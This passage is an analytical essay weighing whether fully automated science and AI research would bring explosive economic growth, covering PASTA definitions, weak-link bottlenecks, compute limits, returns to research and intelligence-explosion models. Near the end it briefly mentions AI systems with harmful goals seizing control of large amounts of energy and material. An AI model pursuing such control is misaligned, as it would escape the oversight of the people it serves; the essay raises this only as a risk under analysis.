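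A defender who answers the definitional objection by adding requirements to the milestone also has to revise her date. If she said 2032 because she was imagining an AI that writes excellent papers, she can't keep that date after agreeing that the AI must also breed mosquitoes and recruit patients. Karnofsky tries to reduce the requirements by arguing that fully automating a fairly small set of activities might be enough, but even that set includes mining and manufacturing.

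### Two readings of PASTA

The phrase "needed to speed up" can be read as setting an even more demanding milestone. On the activity reading, PASTA can do everything people now do to advance science and technology, whether or not progress then speeds up. On the result reading, PASTA automates whatever has to be automated for progress to speed up, so if progress stays slow, PASTA hasn't arrived.

Suppose that by 2045 AI can do everything that people do in drug research, but trials take as long as ever and new drugs arrive only 20 percent faster. On the activity reading, PASTA has arrived, and anyone who said it would bring explosive progress was wrong. On the result reading, with the threshold set at twice the old rate, PASTA hasn't arrived. If simulations replace most trials in 2070 and the rate doubles, it arrives then. On the result reading, the prediction that PASTA brings faster progress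 cannot fail, because nothing counts as PASTA until progress is faster.

On the result reading, doubt about acceleration becomes doubt about the date. A forecaster might give a 50 percent chance that AI will be able to do all the human work by 2060, and a 40 percent chance that, if it can, progress will have doubled by then. Her chance for PASTA by 2060 is 50 percent on the activity reading and 20 percent on the result reading, assuming that progress can't double without the automation. She can choose either reading, but she can't combine the activity reading's 50 percent with the result reading's guaranteed acceleration.

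Karnofsky's posts contain some support for both the activity reading and the result reading. When he introduced PASTA, he wrote that it "could therefore lead to explosive science", which would be a strange way to describe something true by definition. He also argued that it would fit the role particularly well if it were good at making more PASTA systems. Both remarks suggest the activity reading, as does his work on the feedback between ideas and minds. In the weak-point post, though, he asks for whatever degree of automation would "produce the consequences I envision", which is closer to the result reading. I think the activity reading is better because it leaves his series with something to argue for.

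Anthropic has adopted a milestone for its own research that is defined by a result. Rodriguez's *Is Anthropic on the cusp of RSI?* explains that the threshold is the point at which AI speeds up the company's research enough to make two years of progress in one. AI can't cross that threshold without acceleration, but people can still disagree about whether it has. After studying the company's internal data for eleven weeks, METR's best guess was that in October 2026 Anthropic was improving its AI about twice as fast as a year earlier, though the true figure could be anywhere from 1.3 to 3 times. Dean Ball, who now works at OpenAI, notes in Hyperdimensional's *Iron Makes Iron* that Anthropic told prospective investors it "may imminently meet" its definition. Cotra, quoted in thezvi's *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, thought the company seemed to have met it already.

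Anthropic could also cross its threshold while people still chose every experiment, because the threshold depends only on the speed of research. A result milestone can therefore come before full automation, though in the drug example it came twenty-five years after.

In Planned Obsolescence, Cotra writes that she expects a self-sufficient AI population to train much more capable successors quickly, but she leaves this acceleration out of her definition because she wants a minimal threshold. Her ten-year forecast could therefore come true without an intelligence explosion.

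## The case that the milestone could be reached without rapid acceleration

A critic can grant that AI will one day do everything on the longest list of activities and still expect the economy to keep growing at about 2 percent a year. Economists have worked out this position in the most detail, and some of their work responds to I. J. Good's 1965 argument.

### How fast each machine designs the next

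In *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine*, Good (1966) considers a machine that far surpasses any person in every intellectual activity. Designing machines is one of those activities, so the machine could design a better one, which could design a better one still. Good thought an intelligence explosion would follow.

Even if every machine designs a better successor, whether an intelligence explosion follows depends on how long each redesign takes. If the first redesign takes a year and each later one takes half as long as the one before, the machines would get through an unlimited number of redesigns within two years. If each redesign instead takes twice as long as the one before, the first ten take 1,023 years, which is too slow to be called an explosion.

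Aghion, Jones and Jones (2017), in *Artificial Intelligence and Economic Growth*, turn the argument into an equation. If A is the intelligence of the machines, it improves at the rate

dA/dt = A^(1+φ)

which means that its percentage growth rate is proportional to A^φ. If φ is 0.5, growth is twice as fast once intelligence has quadrupled, and intelligence becomes infinite at a finite date. Nothing real becomes infinite, but progress would speed up dramatically before the equation broke down. If φ is −0.5, growth is half as fast once intelligence has quadrupled, and progress fades.

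The number φ combines two effects: better machines are better designers, which raises it, and the easiest improvements run out, which lowers it. Aghion and colleagues note that innovation seems to be getting harder on average, which suggests a low φ. Part of the reason may be that human researchers have ever more to learn before they can contribute, and an AI that could absorb much more of existing knowledge might escape that problem. But the economists point out that if good ideas are running out, AI would face the same shortage. So Good could be right that machines will design better machines and still be wrong that an intelligence explosion would follow.

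### What is essential and yet hard to improve

Even an explosion in intelligence might not cause explosive economic growth. Aghion and colleagues divide work into cognitive and physical tasks and ask what would happen if AI had unlimited ability at the cognitive ones. They think it uncontroversial that the economy also needs the physical ones. A superintelligent architect could finish the drawings for a house in a second, but the bricklayers would still need months.

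In 1967, the economist William Baumol described how an economy tends to shift toward industries whose productivity rises slowly. Tractors made food cheap, and people spent the money they saved on other things, including services such as nursing, where one worker can't look after many more people than before. As this shift continues, overall growth depends more and more on the slow industries. Aghion and colleagues conclude that what limits growth may be "what is essential and yet hard to improve".

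How much the slow tasks matter depends on the elasticity of substitution, σ (sigma), which measures how easily more of one thing makes up for less of another. Left and right shoes have an elasticity of zero, because extra left shoes don't help someone who is short of right ones. Tea and coffee have a much higher elasticity. If σ is below one, total output stays finite even when some tasks become infinitely productive. If σ is one or more, infinite productivity at a single task makes total output infinite.

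The history of computing suggests that σ is below one. Computers do arithmetic about a hundred billion times faster than they did in the Second World War, yet Aghion and colleagues point out that economic growth hasn't accelerated. Power stations have become only modestly more efficient, and the laws of thermodynamics leave limited room for improvement. This is good evidence that faster arithmetic alone isn't enough to accelerate growth. It is weaker evidence about PASTA, because PASTA would also replace the people who decide what to calculate, which faster arithmetic never did.

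In one of the three economists' own examples, AI does all the work of producing ideas, φ is positive, and incomes become infinite in a finite time. A critic who accepts the whole milestone but doubts rapid acceleration can't rely on research tasks that only people can do, because none are left. The critic has to appeal to ideas getting harder to find, physical limits, waiting, or slow work outside research.

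A defender of the growth forecast can reply that superintelligent AI would also find ways to speed up physical tasks. Aghion and colleagues give an equation in which it does, and output explodes along with intelligence. They also suggest replacing that equation with a fixed maximum on the productivity of physical work, in which case output doesn't explode. Economics can't settle which version is more realistic, because that depends on how close today's factories and power stations are to physical limits.

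### How high the last 1 percent lets research go

Karnofsky conceded that the last 1 percent of the work might hold up progress. A simple model shows how much a small remainder could slow it.

Suppose research consists of many equally important tasks, and researchers divide their time evenly among them. AI then takes over a share a of the tasks and can do unlimited amounts of each, while only people can do the rest. If r is the amount of work done on a task, and today's amount is 1, total research output R is

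R = [average of r^((σ−1)/σ) over all tasks]^(σ/(σ−1))

R is 1 today. When σ is below one, the exponent on r is negative, so a task with unlimited work adds nothing to the average. The average then depends only on the human tasks, which make up a share 1−a of the total.

If the researchers whose tasks AI has taken over can't do anything else, r stays at 1 on the human tasks. The most that research can produce, as a multiple of today's output, is then

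(1−a)^(−σ/(1−σ))

Jones and Tonetti (2026), in *Past Automation and Future A.I.*, use this formula for the economy as a whole. But researchers might be able to move to the remaining tasks. With 90 percent of tasks automated, each human task would then get ten times as many people. In general each gets 1/(1−a) times as many, which raises the cap by the same factor, to

(1−a)^(−1/(1−σ))

*Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (Tadepalli, 2026) derives this second cap for AI research. The table gives both caps as multiples of today's research output.

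| Elasticity between tasks | Can freed researchers move? | 50% automated | 90% automated | 99% automated |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.61 | Yes | 5.9 | 366 | 134,000 |
| 0.61 | No | 3.0 | 37 | 1,340 |
| 0.3 | Yes | 2.7 | 27 | 720 |
| 0.3 | No | 1.3 | 2.7 | 7.2 |
| Near 0 | Yes | 2 | 10 | 100 |
| Near 0 | No | 1 | 1 | 1 |

Tadepalli's main estimate of σ is 0.61, and Jones and Tonetti's is 0.3. Both are uncertain when applied to research. Tadepalli takes his from GATE, Epoch AI's model of AI automation, and considers values from 0 to 0.83. At 0.83, research output could rise more than 700,000-fold if 90 percent of tasks were automated and researchers could move to the remaining ones.

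If 1 percent of the work still needs humans, research might stay at today's level or grow more than a hundred thousand times larger, depending on what that work is and whether more people can help with it. If the last human task is pipetting, most researchers could learn it, and a hundred times as many people could pipette. Research could then grow a hundredfold even if no amount of other work made up for a shortage of pipetting. If the last task is surgery, the freed researchers would need years of training, and the lower caps would apply until they had it.

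If what remains is a wait, such as the parasites' weekend, the bottom row applies, because extra people can't shorten it.

These caps are upper limits rather than predictions, because they assume that AI does unlimited work on its own tasks. Tadepalli shows that, in his model, research output can't grow by a larger factor than the combined supply of human and AI labour. To reach 134,000 times today's output, a laboratory would need labour equivalent to at least 134,000 times today's researchers, and the computers to run the AI.

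The table also measures research output, not economic growth. Thirty-seven times as much research wouldn't raise economic growth from 2 percent a year to 74 percent. In Aghion and colleagues' model of an economy where ideas get harder to find, a one-time increase in the automated share of research leaves the economy richer but doesn't change its long-run growth rate. Growth rises for a while, then falls back as the extra research uses up the easier ideas.

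The result is different if automation continues, with AI taking over the same fraction of the remaining tasks every year. A fixed number of researchers then concentrates on fewer and fewer tasks, so the effective amount of research keeps growing. Long-run growth is permanently higher, even though research never stops needing people. A critic who points to a bottleneck therefore has to say whether it will stay the same size or keep shrinking.

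### Weak links across the economy

Jones and Tonetti call the tasks that hold back the rest "weak links", and use the cap without movement to estimate how much these tasks matter. Software accounts for about 2 percent of American GDP. They calculate that if AI did all software work with infinite productivity, GDP would rise by about 2 percent with σ at 0.5, and by less with σ at 0.3.

They then suppose that AI becomes infinitely productive at all cognitive work, which they take to be a third of GDP. With σ at 0.3, GDP rises by only 18 percent. But labour receives about two-thirds of GDP, so the calculation implies that half the workforce, measured by pay, loses its jobs and does no other work. If those workers moved to the remaining tasks and were as productive as the people and machines already there, the same model would give a gain of about 78 percent. That assumption is optimistic, since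 many accountants, for example, would lack the skills to work as electricians. Even so, the gain would happen only once, which is far short of an economy that doubles every year.

Both calculations treat automation as a single event. Jones and Tonetti examine what happens when it continues, starting with the past. They estimate that in American private business since 1950, machines have improved at their tasks 3.6 percentage points a year faster than people have at theirs. They also estimate that productivity growth up to 2023 would have been at least 87 percent lower if no more tasks had switched from people to machines after 1950. By this account, most growth has come from giving machines more of the weak links, which is roughly what PASTA would do for research.

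Nobody has a record of which tasks were automated in each year, so Jones and Tonetti based these estimates on answers from ChatGPT's Deep Research tool, which they asked to list the tasks and estimate when machines took over each one. They call this a "heroic measurement". If the true pace of automation was half what ChatGPT reported, their estimate of the gap between machines and people in private business falls from 3.6 points a year to 0.1.

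Their model of the future has a feedback loop like Karnofsky's. Ideas improve machines, better machines take over more tasks, and the extra output pays for more ideas. If machines keep improving relative to people at the rate seen in private business, growth speeds up but reaches only 2.5 percent by 2075. Average income in 2060 is 13 percent higher than it would be with constant growth.

Jones and Tonetti compare two versions of this scenario. In the first, machines eventually take over every task, and in the second, people always keep 3 percent of tasks. In the long run, growth explodes in the first economy and slows in the second, but it is almost identical in both for 75 years, until about the end of this century. Someone living in the first economy could therefore watch growth for a lifetime without learning that machines would eventually take over every task.

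The other scenario assumes that machines throughout the economy improve as fast as they have in the computer industry. Growth then passes 6 percent by 2030 and approaches 10 percent by 2040. Income becomes infinite before 2060 unless people must always do some essential tasks. This scenario contradicts the forecast much less than the first does. An economy growing at 10 percent doubles about every seven years, which falls short of Karnofsky's explosion but would be extraordinary for a rich country. The simulation also starts with growth of 4.2 percent in 2020, about twice the ordinary rate, so its result for 2030 is not a forecast for the actual economy.

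Jones and Tonetti's numbers are still changing, and they mark the March 2026 version of their paper as preliminary. *Weak links and limits to economic growth*, a critical blog post by Bayesian Investor from July 2026, gives their fastest scenario as 13 percent growth by 2040. The blogger expects at least 30 percent by then, mainly because he thinks automation will happen sooner than Jones and Tonetti assume.

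Neither scenario quite describes a world in which AI has automated science. In Jones and Tonetti's model, ideas are made from the same output as everything else, so research and the rest of the economy automate together. They expect people to keep teaching kindergarten and caring for dementia patients for decades, and in the model such tasks slow research too. Karnofsky expects AI to take over research much sooner. Tasks like teaching kindergarten would then have little effect on the speed of science but would still limit GDP, because inventions such as better batteries don't replace teachers. Scientific progress could therefore accelerate a great deal while measured growth rose only a little.

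Charles Jones gives a shorter version of the argument in *A.I. and Our Economic Future* (Jones, 2026). In his example, computers invert matrices very quickly, but people still have to decide which matrix to invert and which hypothesis to test. He concludes that growth won't accelerate until machines have taken over the vast majority of weak links. The example fits the present better than it fits PASTA, which would also choose the hypothesis.

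### Seven years of trials

Even full automation of science would not eliminate waiting time. Suppose a drug takes ten years to develop, with three to find and design the molecule and seven for trials and approval. If AI cut the three years to zero, the drug would still take seven years, so development would be only about 1.4 times faster, however capable the AI was.

That figure describes the speed of one drug, but patients also care how many drugs arrive each year. Suppose a country begins trials of one new drug a year, and every drug succeeds. In 2035 AI starts producing ten equally good candidates a year, and the country expands its hospitals and recruits enough volunteers to test them all. Because each drug still takes seven years, only one arrives each year until 2042. From then on ten arrive each year, so by this measure medicine is advancing ten times as fast.

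If AI produces ten candidate drugs a year but the country can still test only one, the other nine join a growing queue and output doesn't rise. AI could then help mainly by choosing better drugs to test. Trials often fail, and if better choices doubled the share that succeeded, the same hospitals would produce twice as many medicines. Expanding trials is easier for some diseases than for others. A company testing a new painkiller can recruit in more cities, but one testing a treatment for a disease that affects 300 people can't find ten times as many patients.

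A long delay increases how much each round of progress has to achieve, but it does not by itself limit how fast an economy can grow. If the proceeds of each round pay for the next, an economy that doubles every year has to become 128 times larger in each round when rounds take seven years, but only about 19 percent larger when they take three months.

Waiting limits progress most when each experiment depends on the result of the last. Suppose researchers need five rounds of trials to reach a cure, and each round takes seven years. In each round, they test ten versions of a treatment and build on the best one. They run 50 trials in total, over 35 years. Testing every possible sequence of choices at once would take only seven years but require 100,000 trials. More researchers and hospitals can replace some of the waiting, but the number of trials needed rises steeply with the number of rounds.

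AI research has shorter waits. Chan, Winter and colleagues (2026), in *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?*, say the most important is probably the training run, in which a company creates a new model. A run can take three months or more, which would allow at most four generations a year if each had to finish before the next began. Companies can avoid some of this wait by improving an existing model after its main training, or by finding ways to train with less computation. Chan and colleagues say there is no direct evidence on how much these waits would slow progress.

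They want governments to prepare for a possible intelligence explosion, but they also accept that AI far more capable than people might not speed up technology much, because scientific experiments, supply chains for specialised materials and regulation would still take time. The group includes OpenAI and Anthropic staff as well as academics, so this part of the critics' case is not limited to people who doubt that AI will become very capable.

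### Running out of experiments

AI research also needs computing power to test ideas. Suppose AI systems become as good as human researchers and a company runs a million copies. If the copies have to share the same computers for their experiments, most might spend their time waiting to use them. In that case, AI would have reached the milestone for AI research, but progress would barely speed up.

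Whitfill and Wu (2025), in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, tried to measure the elasticity of substitution between researchers and computing power, which describes how easily one can replace the other. More researchers might design experiments more carefully and learn the same amount from fewer experiments, or they might just have more ideas that they can't test. This elasticity is a different quantity from the one between tasks in the table above. If it is below one, adding researchers without adding computers eventually stops helping. If it is above one, limited computing power need not prevent an intelligence explosion, although research getting harder still could.

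Whitfill and Wu collected 27 observations of OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek between 2014 and 2024, each covering one company in one year. They looked at how the companies responded when the price of computing fell relative to wages. If computing becomes 1 percent cheaper relative to researchers and a company responds by using 2 percent more of it per researcher, the elasticity is 2.

The first estimate of the elasticity, with computing power counted in raw units, was 2.58, which means that companies readily replaced researchers with computing power. If so, they might also be able to replace computing power with AI researchers.

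But researchers may need to test ideas on models nearly as large as the company's best, and those models have been growing. Whitfill and Wu therefore repeated the estimate using the number of such near-frontier experiments instead of raw computing power, and got an elasticity of −0.10. Their model doesn't allow negative values, but the estimate is statistically indistinguishable from zero. If the elasticity is zero, extra researchers can't substitute for experiments, and a million more AI researchers would be almost useless without more experiments.

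The two estimates disagree because computation became cheaper while frontier experiments became more expensive. For example, if the price of computation falls to a tenth but a frontier model needs a hundred times as much of it, an experiment at that scale costs ten times as much as before. Over the same period, companies spent a growing share of their research budgets on computing. This suggests that they were willing to use computing in place of people if what they were buying had become cheaper, but that they couldn't do without it if what they were buying had become more expensive.

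The data are too weak to decide between these accounts. Whitfill and Wu could not observe how much computing power each company used for research, so they assumed it was a third of what the company used for training. They based this ratio on a press report about OpenAI in 2024 and applied it to every company in every year. The assumption holds the number of frontier experiments constant, although that is one of the two quantities whose trade-off they wanted to measure. They warn that this estimate in particular "could be badly wrong".

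The more optimistic estimate has problems too. It falls to 1.49 when Whitfill and Wu use only data from 2020 onward, and to 0.89 when they calculate the price of computing differently. They describe the results of these checks as qualitatively similar, but 0.89 is below one, which means computing power does become a bottleneck. The estimate for frontier experiments stays near or below zero in all of their checks, though every check that uses the same one-third assumption has the same weakness.

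More efficient algorithms would not necessarily remove the bottleneck. If a discovery halves the computing power needed to train a given model, a company can run its old experiments at half the cost. But it can also use the discovery to train a better frontier model, and the experiments that matter are then the ones at the new frontier. In Whitfill and Wu's second model, these effects cancel out, and the company can afford exactly as many frontier experiments as before.

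Better predictions from small experiments could remove the bottleneck. If tests on a model a thousandth of the size reliably predict what will work at full size, a company can run a thousand useful tests with the compute that one full-size test would take. A fixed gain like this only postpones the problem, because the number of tests still doesn't grow with the number of researchers. But if AI researchers kept getting better at predicting full-size results from small tests, they could run more and more useful experiments.

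Chan and colleagues report that researchers can already make some predictions from very small experiments, but that these may reveal little about what works as frontier models grow. They suggest that governments consider requiring AI companies to report how they divide research spending among people, computing power for experiments and computing power to run AI researchers. These figures would replace the one-third assumption with actual data.

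## The case that acceleration survives the bottlenecks

A shortage of experiments or a two-year trial slows research, but the pace of research could still keep increasing. When AI does the research, each improvement in AI adds to the capacity for making the next one, although the next one is also harder to find. Defenders of the growth forecast argue that this capacity can grow faster than the difficulty. Their evidence is strongest for AI software, meaning the algorithms, data and code behind AI systems, weaker for chips and factories, and weakest for medicine.

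### Returns to research effort

If a company's AI systems do all its research on AI software, using a fixed number of computers, then doubling the software's efficiency lets the same computers run twice as many automated researchers. Whether progress then speeds up depends on the returns to research effort, r, which is roughly how many times the software's efficiency doubles when the total research done so far doubles. If r is above one, doubling the total research more than doubles the number of automated researchers, and progress accelerates. If r is exactly one, progress continues at a steady rate, and if r is below one, it slows.

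Chan and colleagues calculate the speed of this process with a standard equation from growth economics. If A is the quality of the software and E is the amount of research labour, then

dA/dt = A^(1−β) × E^λ

Here λ measures how much extra researchers speed up progress, β measures how quickly ideas get harder to find, and r is λ/β. Once AI does all the research, E is proportional to A, so the percentage growth rate of A is proportional to A^(λ−β). The difference λ−β plays the same role as φ in Aghion and colleagues' version of Good's argument, and it is positive exactly when r is above one.

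The values come from Anson Ho and Parker Whitfill, who estimated r for three areas of AI research in 2025, with central estimates from 1.2 to 1.9. Chan and colleagues average the underlying figures to get a λ of 1.40 and a β of 1.01, which makes r about 1.39. They start from recent estimates that better software doubles the efficiency of AI training every 4.5 months. The first column of numbers below follows their calculation, and the other two keep β but lower λ.

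| Months needed | r = 1.39 | r = 1 | r = 0.7 |
|---|---|---|---|
| First doubling of efficiency | 4.5 | 4.5 | 4.5 |
| Fifth doubling | 1.5 | 4.5 | 10 |
| Ninth doubling | 0.5 | 4.5 | 24 |
| All nine doublings | 17 | 40.5 | 108 |

With r at 1.39, nine doublings take about a year and a half, and by the end progress is more than ten times as fast as it was at the start. With r at 0.7, the same nine doublings take nine years, and progress slows to about 15 percent of its original pace.

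The data are consistent with both cases. The 90 percent interval for r is 1.07 to 3.21 for language models, but 0.73 to 2.09 for computer vision and 0.38 to 2.71 for the remaining area. Tadepalli also lists an estimate of 0.83 for computer chess.

The estimates may be too high because computing power grew quickly during the years they cover. Some discoveries, such as the transformer, the design behind today's language models, bring much larger gains when there is a lot of computing power than when there is little. Part of the progress credited to research may therefore have come from bigger computers, and a loop that ran on a fixed number of computers would have a lower r. Ho and Whitfill also measured research labour by counting authors on published papers, which could bias the result in either direction.

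Other omissions suggest that r is higher than estimated. Most estimates leave out improvements that companies make to a model after its main training. They also treat a better AI researcher as equivalent to some larger number of worse ones, although a brilliant researcher may do work that no number of mediocre ones could.

The average for λ implies that doubling the number of researchers makes progress 2.6 times as fast. This is surprisingly high, since economists usually assume that doubling the number at most doubles the pace, because researchers duplicate one another's work. But if λ were 1 and r stayed at 1.39, progress would still become ten times as fast, though it would take about 23 months instead of 17.

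A more serious problem is that the calculation holds only if no other bottleneck appears, as Chan and colleagues say. It therefore assumes away the shortage of experiments that Whitfill and Wu tried to measure. The calculation can be used to answer critics who expect ideas to run out, but not those who expect a shortage of computers.

### Fast progress that fades

Progress could jump a long way when AI takes over the research. The size of that jump doesn't depend on r, which determines whether progress keeps accelerating afterward. Chan and colleagues estimate that OpenAI alone can generate about ten trillion tokens a day (tokens are the word fragments that a language model reads or writes). An AI system uses about 500,000 tokens on work that would take a human researcher a day. OpenAI could therefore run about 20 million automated researchers, give or take a factor of ten, while leading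 AI companies employ thousands of human ones. The estimate assumes that AI with expert ability would cost no more to run than today's systems.

If r is only 0.7 but the switch to automated researchers makes software progress ten times as fast, the first doubling of efficiency takes two weeks instead of four and a half months, and each later doubling takes 23 percent longer than the one before. Measured at the old pace, the company makes about 3.5 years' worth of progress in the first year, 1.1 in the second and 0.7 in the third. By then it is moving more slowly than it did before automation, because the old pace depended on hiring more people and buying more computers every year.

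With r at 1.39 and no jump, the first year brings only about 1.4 years' worth of progress, even though progress later explodes. The fading case brings more progress in its first year, so the first year alone is not enough to tell which case will explode.

Davidson and Houlden (2025), in *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be?*, consider the initial jump, r, and how close software already is to its physical limits. They estimate a 60 percent chance that an explosion following full automation of AI research would compress more than three years of progress into one. The example with r at 0.7 would pass that test, so progress could be that fast even if the critics are right that the acceleration won't sustain itself. Governments would still have only one year to prepare for changes they had expected over three or four.

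Burtsev's *Recursive Criticality of AI Self-Improvement* (2026) draws the same distinction using a number like the one epidemiologists use for the spread of a disease. The number is above one if a small gain in AI's research ability leads to a larger gain in the next development cycle, and below one if such gains die out. Hiring more staff or buying more computers can speed up progress without changing this number. When the number has only just risen above one, self-improvement may look like ordinary progress for some time, and the number can fall below one again as discoveries get harder.

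Even if r stays above one, waiting limits how fast progress can accelerate. If the doublings in the column for r = 1.39 continued in the same pattern past the ninth, software would become infinitely efficient after about 19 months, which is impossible. *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* (Ord, 2026) shows that growth can approach infinity at a finite date only if the time between one generation of AI and the next shrinks toward zero. If that time can't fall below some minimum, progress may still be faster than exponential, but it can't become infinite at a finite date.

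In Chan and colleagues' calculation, every doubling after the second takes less time than a three-month training run, so a company would have to achieve several doublings with each run or achieve them between runs.

### Accelerating while people still do some of the work

A calculation that begins once AI does all the research can't persuade a critic who thinks people will always have to do some of it. In Tadepalli's model, people keep some of the tasks in AI research at every level of technology, but progress can still accelerate with no extra people or computers.

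For that to happen, AI has to take over more of the tasks, which Tadepalli calls capability, and do more work with the same computing power on the tasks it has already taken over, which he calls efficiency. If AI gets more efficient but takes over nothing new, the remaining human tasks limit research to the ceilings described earlier. If it takes over new tasks but gets no more efficient, the company has to spread the same computers over more work. For example, a hundred automated researchers who write code and then learn to design experiments would have to divide their time between the two.

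Tadepalli therefore replaces r with two numbers. Efficiency returns are the number of times that efficiency doubles each time cumulative research doubles. Human tasks place a ceiling on research, and capability returns are the number of times that this ceiling doubles each time cumulative research doubles. Progress keeps accelerating only if both numbers are above one, and the lower one eventually determines the pace.

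One estimate of efficiency returns compares the growth of efficiency, about 2.5-fold a year, with the growth of research staff at leading AI companies, about 2.4-fold. The ratio of the logarithmic growth rates is 1.07, with a 95 percent interval of 0.45 to 2.52. At that ratio, each doubling of research makes AI about 2.1 times as efficient, slightly above the twofold gain needed to keep the process going.

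Capability returns are harder to estimate because nobody has a list of the tasks in AI research that shows which ones AI can do. Tadepalli instead uses METR's time horizon, which is the length of task, measured by how long a skilled person needs, that an AI system completes with a 50 percent success rate. The horizon has doubled every 131 days since 2023, and he attributes 46 percent of that growth to better software. From the lengths of METR's 96 test tasks, he estimates that each doubling automates about 60 percent of the work that people still do. These figures give capability returns of 3.45, with an interval of 0.60 to 8.22.

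To see how often both conditions hold, Tadepalli ran 200,000 simulations with inputs drawn from the ranges in the published evidence. Progress kept accelerating in 49 percent of them. In another 37 percent, AI took over tasks quickly enough but didn't get cheap enough. He warns that 49 percent isn't the probability of an intelligence explosion, because the data are too poor to estimate that probability. How fast efficiency improves matters most. None of the simulations in the slowest fifth for efficiency progress produced lasting acceleration, while 85 percent of those in the fastest fifth did.

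If Tadepalli is right, the more likely problem in AI research is that AI labour won't get cheaper fast enough on the tasks AI can do. Critics usually worry instead about the tasks it can't do.

The estimate of 3.45 depends on treating a task's length as its difficulty. Tadepalli assumes that AI can do every task shorter than its time horizon and none that is longer. This is a reasonable simplification for programming but a poor one for a laboratory, where AI might be able to plan a month of experiments but not to pipette. The assumption also doesn't fit tasks that require permission, since a regulator may insist that a person sign an application even though signing takes only a minute. Like Chan and colleagues' calculation, the model also leaves out the computing power that researchers use for experiments.

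If Tadepalli's model is right, AI progress can accelerate without AI ever reaching the milestone of automating all AI research. Another doubling of the time horizon cuts the last 1 percent that worried Karnofsky to about 0.4 percent, which raises the ceiling on research about tenfold. The model assumes that there are no tasks people will never hand over to AI, so a critic who identifies one has found a bottleneck that the model leaves out, but identifying a task that AI can't do yet isn't enough.

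### Loops through chips and the economy

The number of automated researchers depends on chips and the money to buy them, as well as on software. In *When Does Automating AI Research Produce Explosive Growth?*, Davidson, Halperin and colleagues (2026) model these connections as a network in which research and automation in one sector make research in other sectors more productive.

Feedback across two sectors can produce acceleration that neither sector would produce alone. Suppose a doubling of research yields 0.7 doublings of software efficiency and 0.5 doublings of chip performance. Both numbers are below one, so feedback through either sector alone would fade. But better software and better chips both increase the number of automated researchers, so one doubling of research gives 0.7 + 0.5 = 1.2 doublings of the research workforce, and progress accelerates.

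A further loop runs through the economy, because higher output pays for more research, which raises output again. Davidson and colleagues find that growth becomes explosive, meaning that the growth rate itself keeps rising, if the technological and economic loops together outweigh the growing difficulty of finding ideas. In their simple simulation based on trends in AI progress, AI does all software research and automation in other sectors is only 5 percent. The model reaches a singularity, the point at which its quantities become infinite, within six years.

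The 5 percent shows that the software loop might need little help from the rest of the economy. But the simulation begins with software research already fully automated, which is one of the points in dispute. Ord also argues that the singularity can't happen unless the time taken by each cycle of the loop shrinks toward zero. Chan and colleagues note that better hardware typically depends on manufacturing and construction that take years, so six years would allow only a few rounds of improvement in chip factories.

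Davidson and colleagues conclude that bottlenecks don't overturn the result if AI takes over tasks fast enough. In the task model, the ceiling on research rises each time the share of tasks done by humans halves, by a factor of 2.7 if the elasticity is 0.3 and researchers can move to the remaining tasks. Growth can keep accelerating as long as the ceiling rises fast enough to make up for ideas getting harder to find.

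The disagreement about bottlenecks is therefore partly an empirical question about how fast human tasks disappear. Tadepalli gives a rough estimate of that rate for AI research. Chan and colleagues say that no data exist on the rate in other fields, or on how strongly the remaining tasks would slow those fields.

*Explosive Growth from AI Automation* (Erdil and Besiroglu, 2023) uses a simpler model to show how much the loop through the economy can add. For the American economy as a whole, r is only about 0.32, so doubling research raises productivity by about 25 percent. On its own, a research loop that weak would fade quickly. But if AI can replace workers, an economy can build more workers just as it builds more machines. Doubling both doubles output, and the extra research makes everything 25 percent more productive, so output rises 2.5-fold. The economy can then invest more than twice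 as much in the next round.

The argument works even if land and other inputs that can't be increased hold production back. Growth accelerates as long as doubling the machines and AI workers raises output more than about 1.6-fold, before counting the effect of the extra research. But the model assumes that AI can replace people in nearly all work, including nursing and bricklaying, so it rules out bottlenecks from slow human tasks from the start. This makes it a good argument that growth would explode in a fully automated economy, but weak evidence that automating science alone would be enough.

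### Automating a few activities completely

Karnofsky tried to bridge this gap by shortening the list of what AI has to automate. In the post where he conceded that the last 1 percent might hold up progress, he suggested that it could be enough for AI systems to develop more and more efficient computers, solar panels, mining and manufacturing robots, and space probes. The robots would dig up the materials for more panels and computers, the panels would supply the power, and the computers would run more AI systems to design better versions of each technology. The probes would build further computers in space, where energy and metal are abundant.

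This is a good reply to Jones and Tonetti's argument about weak links, because robots and solar panels can multiply without teachers or nurses. Energy, materials and computing power could grow explosively while hospitals and schools worked much as they do now. GDP might miss much of this growth, but Karnofsky's concern wasn't only about GDP. One consequence he mentions is that AI systems with harmful goals could gain control of dangerous amounts of energy and material.

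The set may be small, but nearly everything in it is physical, so a single supplier that still needs people could limit the whole loop. Karnofsky admits he hasn't shown that AI could avoid such bottlenecks, though he expects closer study to support him.

Forethought's *Once AI research is automated, will AI progress accelerate?* gives the software loop about a 50 percent chance of sustaining accelerating progress by itself, compared with about 65 percent for the loop through chip technology and 80 percent for the loop through chip production. These estimates are judgments supported by qualitative arguments. One reason to expect the production loop to be the most likely to keep accelerating is that a second factory makes as many chips as the first, whereas a second year of research may find fewer good ideas. But the production loop would also be the slowest to start, because factories take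 years to build, while software can be copied in seconds.

### A very large gain that happens once

Even if people keep some tasks forever, so that growth eventually returns to normal, there could be an extraordinary boom first. Erdil and Besiroglu estimate how large it could be by applying the task model's ceiling to the whole economy, using the version where freed workers can move. With 10 percent of tasks left to people and an elasticity of 0.5, output rises 100-fold. With Jones and Tonetti's elasticity of 0.3, it rises about 27-fold.

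In Jones and Tonetti's example, AI takes over only cognitive work, people keep two-thirds of all tasks, and the same ceiling is just 78 percent above today's output. The size of the one-off gain therefore depends mainly on how much physical work AI can also do, and automating science wouldn't determine that.

Whether such a gain counts as explosive growth depends on how long it takes. Erdil and Besiroglu set the threshold at a year in which world output exceeds its previous peak by 30 percent. A 100-fold rise would average slightly more than 30 percent a year if it took 17 years, and less than 10 percent if it took 50, still several times today's rate.

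Erdil and Besiroglu consider this argument less robust than their others. The ceiling assumes unlimited AI labour, but if AI adds only nine times as much work as people and machines already put into each task, output can't rise more than tenfold, even with full automation. They also have no good evidence of how many tasks people would keep, and they concede that the gain could arrive too slowly to produce explosive growth in any year.

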